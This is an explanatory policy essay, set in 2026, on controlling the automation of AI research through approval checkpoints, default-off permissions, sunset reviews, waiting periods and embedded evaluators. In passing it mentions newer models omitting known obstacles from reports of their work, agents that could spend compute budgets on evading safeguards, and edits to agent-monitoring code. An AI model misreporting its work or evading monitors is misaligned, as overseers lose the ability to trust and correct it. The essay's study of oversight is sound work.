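# Approval checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews for AI research automation

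## AI research automation and the three devices for controlling it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. Most of it happens through internal deployment, where a company runs its newest models on its own computers, often before releasing them publicly. The models work as agents, programs that can write and run code, start other agents and work for hours without new instructions. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and develop their own successors with no people involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says this has not happened yet and is possible but not inevitable.

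Before that point there are many smaller steps, and at each one somebody gives agents a bit more freedom or doesn't stop them from taking it. Approval checkpoints, default-off authorizations and sunset reviews are meant to make each step a deliberate human choice. It isn't clear that they would, because people under pressure can sign a form without deciding anything.

### What the work consists of

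*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This includes both safety research and work on making models more capable.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would be better at mathematics if its training text contained fewer near-identical web pages. She writes a filter to remove them, prepares one dataset with it and one without, trains a small model on each, watches both runs for crashes and compares the scores. She then decides whether the idea deserves a larger and much more expensive test. Much of this work is programming and monitoring runs, and coming up with the idea is a small part of it.

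*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts the work that companies delegate into four functions. Sorting by function shows who is in charge of the work, which a list of activities leaves out. Execution is doing the work, such as writing research code or generating and filtering training data. Review is checking it, both by watching agents for harmful behaviour and by judging the quality of their plans and results. Direction-setting is deciding which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving go/no-go decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, or weakening the oversight of agents.

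An agent that writes the filter and trains the two small models is executing, and a second agent that reads the code for bugs is reviewing. An agent that came up with the filter set the direction. If it can also commit a month of the company's chip time to the full-scale version, it is authorizing.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute (processing time on AI chips), but the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale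 models.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic describes direction-setting as their only meaningful role. But the agents designed every experiment, and Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of direction-setting. The claim that "people still set the direction" can therefore be true of a project in which agents make every choice after people pose the question.

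### The automation scale

Anthropic uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI to measure how much of the work AI does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI's version splits AI research into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Anthropic calls these ratings automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below illustrates them using the web-page filter, and its examples are not Epoch AI's.

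| Level | What the rating means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes the filter, trains the models and compares them herself |
| AL1, marginal | Occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | She asks a chatbot to tidy up her write-up |
| AL2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model drafts the filter code and she checks every line |
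| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | An agent builds the filter and both datasets; she picks the settings and combines the results |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves outputs | She asks whether the filter helps; an agent codes, trains and compares, and she signs off on the answer |
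| AL5, autonomous | End to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the duplicates, invents the filter, tests it and puts it into the next model's training data |

Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are quite subjective. A bigger limitation for controlling agents is that the scale measures how work gets done but not whether an agent needs permission to do it. One AL4 agent may need a researcher's approval before each training run, while another may start fifty runs overnight and show her the results in the morning. Both fit the rubric because a person supervises and approves the output. A company could stop requiring approval before each run, and its automation figures might not change.

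Averages can also hide differences between lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents could lead a modest share of tasks across a company but every task in one line of research, and they want companies to flag such lines separately. Chan and colleagues propose lists of AI permissions as a separate metric.

### How far automation has gone

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. As of May 2026 the share was more than 80%, and by November 2026 it was above 90%, according to an Anthropic product announcement quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. The share is now too close to 100% to show much further change, and it measures only the quantity of code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost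 certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

The share of research work that Claude "leads" is more informative. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. On the first measure, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that Claude led (AL4) 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these shares from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for doing this and that using AI systems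 to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run in agent workdays of eight hours each. It reported in September 2026 that, until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the ratio was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues put the November figure at 5.7.

That last unit is somewhat uncertain, because Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the same 5.7 per researcher per calendar day. If that is right, the ratio per working day would be closer to eight in a five-day week, and the jump from 3.1 is not a like-for-like comparison, though the ratio increased under either unit.

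Running time also doesn't measure results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind the 5.7 figure, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Infobae reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for all of the rise. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Without help, agents handled 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of those to write code for inference systems, the software that serves a finished model to its users.

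The companies produced all of these figures themselves. They chose the measures, did the counting and decided what to publish. Outside checking has started but is limited. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR got high-level access to Anthropic, which then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but readers outside the company can't retrace how METR reached them.

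People still make the large go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues, who are alarmed about the trend, find that decision-making is the least automated function. Senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees hold the consequential approvals. People also supply most of the big ideas, although this has begun to change. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae.

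People have authority over the highest-level decisions, but they read only a very small fraction of what agents do at lower levels. Company policies and proposed laws cover some of the decisions in between, but unevenly.

### Between a ban and a free hand

Take a company whose agents can already design a training experiment and write the code for it. A researcher has to approve each experiment before it starts. The company is considering whether to let agents start experiments without approval, up to a set compute budget.

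Automating AI research is attractive because it could make the work faster. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. They connect this to Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering about how the slow part of a process limits the whole. If a fraction *w* of the time goes to waiting for people and the agents become *k* times faster at everything else, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*), which can never exceed 1/*w*. With *w* at 0.8, even infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, whereas removing the wait without speeding up the agents would make it five times as fast.

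A whole laboratory would gain much less than that, because a researcher who keeps one agent waiting is often busy with another. At OpenAI, two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Still, the calculation shows why approvals look like the obvious thing to cut, and why they look worse as agents get faster.

A compute budget that agents can use at their own discretion brings its own risks. Pistillo and colleagues consider it an especially important permission to measure, because it limits how far agents could pursue their own research directions. They worry that an agent could use the budget to get better at evading the company's safeguards. Wasted compute may well become a problem sooner. According to Infobae's breakdown of the November report, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of training-run launches without help, so unattended agents could use up the budget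 on failed runs.

An outright ban would forbid agents to start any training run, which would prevent both problems but eliminate none of the waiting. Under unrestricted automation, agents could start any run the company's machines had room for. The three devices fall between these policies, letting agents have the budget only if someone grants it.

A checkpoint requires a named person or body to give approval before agents receive more autonomy. For example, the head of research might have to sign before the first agent starts a run on its own, and again before anyone raises an agent's budget. The weakness of a checkpoint is that it covers only the steps somebody thought to list. If the list includes raising an agent's budget but not pooling two hundred agents' budgets into one very large experiment, the pooling can go ahead without approval.

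A default-off authorization is a permission that does not exist until someone grants it, so silence or an inconclusive review leaves it ungranted. Without it, the agents' accounts would have no technical means of starting a run. The team that wants the change would have to show, for instance, that the spending cap holds when agents try to get past it and that monitoring catches a run with a hidden purpose. If the reviewers can't agree whether the evidence is good enough, researchers keep approving experiments one at a time. Pooling also stays off, because nobody has turned it on.

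A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. In a sunset review, people examine the permission before that date and decide whether to renew it, change it or let it expire. The agents' budget, for example, might run for six months. Before it lapsed, reviewers would look at what the agents had spent it on, which runs a researcher would have refused, and whether the agents now using the permission still resembled the ones it was granted to. Success rates on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so by October an open-ended approval given in March would have covered agents that the approver had never assessed.

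A company can adopt any of these devices without the others. With only a checkpoint, one signature could cover every model the company builds for years. If the company had only a sunset clause, an engineer could switch the budget on without asking anybody, and the first real discussion would come six months later, when teams had already built their work around it. The settings matter as much as the choice of device. A tiny budget that lapses every two weeks is close to a ban, while an enormous one that renews on a one-line email is close to no restriction.

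## Existing and proposed rules for approving more autonomy

As of early December 2026, an AI company can hand more of its research to agents without outside approval. Its own safety framework may give senior staff a say in the decision once a model becomes capable enough, and a few laws require the company to describe how it manages internal use. Company leaders have been asking for stricter rules since September. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, eleven weeks of these requests had produced no new laws and no real enforcement.

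### The companies' own frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds, for AI research automation, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met.

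In November Anthropic decided that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

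The policy pairs each threshold with two lists of measures, one that Anthropic plans to carry out itself and one that it recommends for the whole industry. For research automation, Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work (which AI searches for signs of trouble), regular tests of how its models behave, and published Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry list recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even an insider with the highest level of access couldn't use them to cause one. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

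Crossing the threshold increases monitoring and reporting but doesn't remove any of the agents' permissions. The closest thing to a burden of proof is the duty to argue that the models are safe, which is on the list Anthropic doesn't promise to follow.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a firm requirement for an "affirmative case" on misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In a change log entry dated 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which also dropped its commitment to hold back regardless of what competitors did.

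Anthropic's announcement of its new policy, *responsible scaling policy v3*, promises Risk Reports on its models every three to six months, with external review in certain circumstances. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help choose its board, has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but observes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. A Risk Report isn't a sunset review, because it doesn't renew a permission that would otherwise expire.

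Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and it reported finishing one round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a company can move a review date that it set for itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer about who approves. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. AI self-improvement is one of the three kinds of capability the framework tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The development requirement is the part of the framework that most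 clearly applies to models that are never released outside the company.

Google DeepMind came closer to a checkpoint on research automation in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company already reviewed a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before publicly launching a model that had reached a relevant capability level. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Google's own governance bodies decide on the approvals. Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's sets an end date for approvals.

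All three frameworks depend mainly on what a model can do, and much less on what the company lets it do. The company in the previous section, for example, lets agents start training runs within a compute budget. It could raise that budget tenfold without anyone reopening the safety assessment, because the model's capabilities would not have changed. A new model working under the old budget would be more likely to prompt a reassessment.

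### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual in covering internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must send the state summaries of those assessments, by default every three months, and review the framework once a year. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't need official approval before giving agents more autonomy.

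SB 53 leaves companies to write the standards by which the state will judge them, and a company can also write a different document for itself. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the framework weaker and complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Calvin's complaint seems fair as far as approvals go. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* treats it as a warning about mandatory risk reports in general, since a company that wants to game one probably can.

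New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach, requiring published frameworks and incident reports. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories give the European AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, and they update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They also promise not to proceed if they judge the risks unacceptable, though again the companies make that judgment themselves. The main reporting deadline is tied to a market launch, which may come months after agents based on the model have started doing research.

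In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would apply to developers that use more than a set amount of training compute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a clause that would stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since said in a summary that more protective state laws would stand. The disputed duties all involve disclosure or checking, and none would require developers to get permission before automating more research.

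Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would restrict companies far more. AI companies would need a public charter to operate, from Congress if they were worth $1 billion or more and otherwise from a new federal authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), each charter would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The reapproval requirement is a real sunset clause, but it applies to the whole company, and ten years is too long to be a serious check on agents whose abilities change within months. The proposal is still only a framework, and nobody has introduced it as a bill.

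Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations exist. The pause would work like a default-off authorization for the whole industry, because development would stay paused until the government acted.

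Any of these rules could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party appears to have a mandate to act on AI. It is unclear what form this will take, and incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI that might cut into their jurisdictions.

### Earlier calls for human approval

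The idea that people should have to approve AI self-improvement is older than the current debate. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing listing several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by building new systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance".

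Read literally, the statement is a default-off rule, under which the system shouldn't even be *able* to improve itself until a person permits it. But the statement didn't define approval, which could mean that a researcher reads an agent's plan for a training run and changes half of it, or that they click "yes" on forty requests in a morning.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. It proposes four safeguards for when agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. Developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after agents take over that work. They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs. They should also quickly tell their home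 government about potentially catastrophic new risks and protect their software from theft.

The first two bear directly on approval. A manager can't meaningfully approve a training process that nobody in the company understands, and a rule against unauthorized runs does little if an agent can start one unnoticed. The paper is better on the conditions for meaningful approval than on who should give it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed external sign-off, which would at least take the final decision away from the people who gain most from approval.

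In a memo of 30 November 2026 summarised by Ya Libnan, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for shared limits on how far AI systems may outstrip human intelligence. Each threshold would be a checkpoint that a company could cross only after proving its safeguards. It is unclear from the summary who would judge the proof.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the more detailed proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the essay already included a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement,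 but only as a possible subject for global talks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, makes the speed limit one of five principles for legislation. He doesn't propose to ban the use of AI in AI research. He describes that use as a spectrum that runs from unremarkable jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to pursue.

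Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that lists the terms in some detail, adds that there would likely be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

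Suppose a company finishes training a much stronger model on 1 March and a 60-day wait starts that day. Nobody could use the model to write training code or design experiments for its successor until 30 April. The company could still use its older models for both. Its security team could probably use the new model immediately to look for vulnerabilities in the company's systems.

On 30 April the new model could start work on its successor, and the speed limit itself wouldn't require anyone to have approved this. The limit is therefore the reverse of a default-off authorization, because the model could go ahead even if the reviewers were still undecided when the time ran out. The wait does give reviewers time to examine the model before it starts changing the company's research, when objecting is still fairly easy, but someone else would need the power to act on their objections.

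Amodei's other principles would provide some of that power. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training and deployment as well as public release. Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block models that exceeded a threshold without meeting its requirements. Amodei suggests the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards institute, for this job.

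The fifth principle is the plan's real checkpoint. Officials would only have to show that the model was too capable for its safeguards, not that harm was imminent. But like the companies' own frameworks, it is triggered by a model's capabilities, so it might not be triggered if a company gave the same model far more freedom.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the speed limit on itself. It plans to wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using it in research to improve future models, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story, Amodei says that the company may lengthen the wait over time and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation. Anthropic can end the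 trial at any time, but it should reveal practical problems, such as how to keep a model away from some research teams and not others.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei would require every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. They would judge independently whether its safety practices and risk controls were adequate, and verify that these worked as the company described. The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations. His model is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

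In the first essay he also wanted evaluators to report incidents and help assess both finished models and how companies train them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". These roles would not give evaluators a veto. An evaluator who discovered that agents had been starting training runs without the required approval could report it, but somebody else would have to stop them.

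Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about influence. The arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. This would be quite useful for approvals, because an evaluator could check a claim such as "A researcher reviews every run above this budget" against the logs.

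GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments start with how companies monitor internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that frontier companies must not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. It also asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

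The first arrangements fall short of what the companies promised. Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, he writes that the labs in general aren't giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

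METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, released on 5 November, is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish defends the study's heavy redactions by arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, and it would also apply to much of what an embedded evaluator might want to tell the public about research agents.

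### Too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports waiting periods but thinks Amodei's is too short. The project had already proposed "deployment lags", mandatory waits before companies use a new model for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. By his estimate, Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

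These estimates come from the group's own forecasting model and are highly uncertain. They also rest on what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that released six small upgrades instead of one large one might never have to wait, unless the agency compared each upgrade with the last model that had completed the full waiting period.

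Anthropic has also postponed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the modeled figure is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, controlling which models may do research matters much more than controlling when a large training run starts.

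Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety work needs, and that disagreement underlies the numbers. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. On that view, an extra two months is welcome but doesn't change much.

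Lifland also prefers a cap on the compute that companies may spend on AI research over Amodei's system of judging each model. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case regulation could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any checkpoint, including those inside companies. A compute cap avoids it because nobody has to judge a model's safety, but it would also slow harmless research.

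Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support its chief executive's plan. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted, a draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's fifth principle is almost the opposite. Bullock advises judging the company by its actions, which seems right until it backs a bill that contains this principle.

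One objection to these rules is that they treat ordinary research as a danger. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity on his site Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials to build more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously. As far as he knows, no technology has ever done this.

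METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball accepts this as good evidence of weak recursion, but he suspects that the tasks are very often specified by human researchers working towards goals that human managers set. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI because the abilities that raise the risks also help with medicine, industrial chemistry and AI safety.

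Ball nevertheless says that humans must stay in charge of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact" and supports laws to enforce this worldwide. He also supports embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, and audits for the largest companies. His argument therefore works better against a ban than against approval rules, because requiring a named person to approve each increase in an agent's authority would not affect most weak recursion.

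It does create a problem for the waiting period, which would stop a researcher from using a new model to write data filters even if she checked every line. Ball notes that research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) can also improve capabilities, so the exception for safety work might allow much of the work that the speed limit is supposed to delay.

His own distinction is also hard to turn into a rule. In one project, people set the question and the scoring, but Anthropic's agents have already designed every experiment. That isn't strong recursion, but people were no longer planning the research in much detail. A law that applied only once AI could develop its successor autonomously would take effect after companies had handed most of the intermediate decisions to AI, probably without anyone formally approving the handover.

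David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in remarks quoted by Ya Libnan. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while companies with many small custom models cannot. That would be a good reason to limit the rules to frontier companies, as Amodei says he intends.

### Which devices exist only on paper

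The table sorts the main rules by what they would require a company to do. The rules in the middle column are in use or in force, though many are voluntary.

| Device | In use or in force | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before wider internal use | Google DeepMind's internal safety case reviews; OpenAI's leadership decisions on safeguards. Both are voluntary and depend on model capabilities | Forethought's external sign-off; the Altman and Brockman thresholds; the government power to block models in Amodei's fifth principle |
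| Default-off authorization for self-improvement | None | The 2024 Beijing red line; the industry-wide pause in the Sanders and Casar bill |
| Waiting period before a model does AI research | Anthropic's 14-day trial, announced but voluntary | Amodei's 60 to 90 days; the longer lag that Lifland prefers |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | None | Jayapal's ten-year company charters |
| Scheduled review, with no permission at stake | Anthropic's Risk Reports; SB 53's summaries and annual framework reviews; model reports under the EU Code | Quarterly public reports by embedded evaluators, as GovAI recommends |
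| Outside checking of company practice | First voluntary agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI | Amodei's legal requirement for every frontier company |

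## What triggers a checkpoint and what the request must contain

A company that wants a checkpoint on autonomy has to write down in advance which changes need approval. Current frameworks mostly leave out changes in what people let a model do. The company also has to decide what a request must contain, because an approver who gets only two paragraphs and a deadline can do little except approve it.

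### One request from start to finish

At the company whose agents may start training runs within a compute budget, a team lead wants to raise the budget from 1,000 to 3,000 chip-hours a week. Company rules send any such increase to the head of research, so proposing it triggers the checkpoint. This works best if the job scheduler enforces the old limit until the head of research changes it, because then the checkpoint doesn't depend on the team lead remembering the rule.

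The request describes the new permission precisely enough that someone could later tell whether agents had exceeded it. For example, it might say "Agents on the data-filtering project, running the current model, may start runs of up to 50 chip-hours each and 3,000 a week in total until 30 June." A request to "let agents experiment more freely" is too vague because it sets no limits to check against. The team lead also explains what the company gains and why a smaller change, such as quicker human approvals, wouldn't be enough.

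An evidence file supports the request and should include any tests that went badly. For this budget, it might contain records of attempts to get agents past the spending cap, a log of every run under the old budget, and a researcher's judgment of which of those runs she would have refused.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how a file can fall short. One section argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) originally concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but ordinary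 readers had only Anthropic's summaries.

Summaries can mislead even when a fuller version exists. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An approver inside the company, and ideally an embedded evaluator, should therefore get the underlying results.

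If agents draft the request, a person should take the evidence directly from the logs. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

The head of research then approves the request, refuses it or grants a narrower permission, and gives reasons. Under a default-off rule, the old limit stays if she can't decide. She may attach conditions: the permission covers only the current model, runs stop whenever monitoring is down, and a researcher reads a random tenth of the runs each week. A third person could check each of these, unlike a condition such as "agents must be used responsibly".

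Finally, somebody files a record of the request, the evidence, the decision, any dissent and the conditions. The most useful entry is probably the exact level that the head of research approved, because people will need it to judge every later increase.

### Choosing the trigger

A company could use the automation scale as a trigger, for instance by requiring approval before any category of research task moves from AL3 to AL4. Regulators may soon have the data for this, since Pistillo and colleagues report that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels. But a rating describes work that agents have already done, so they may have had the extra freedom for months before the rating rises. The rating is also easy to game. A researcher can keep a project at "AI collaborates" by making one token choice in the middle of it, and whoever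 defines the task categories can split or merge them until none reaches AL4.

A limit on the compute agents may use without approval is a better trigger because software can enforce it, with a scheduler refusing any job that goes over the limit. Deciding what to count is difficult. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents consumed more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. This usage comes from the agents' own reading, reasoning and code-writing. A cap on experiments alone would exclude all of it, and a cap in dollars would depend on what the company charged itself.

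Teams could also get around a compute cap by splitting one big run across several accounts, or by having a researcher click "start" on a list of runs that an agent wrote. Some of the most serious changes need hardly any compute; editing the code that monitors agents, for example, might take seconds.

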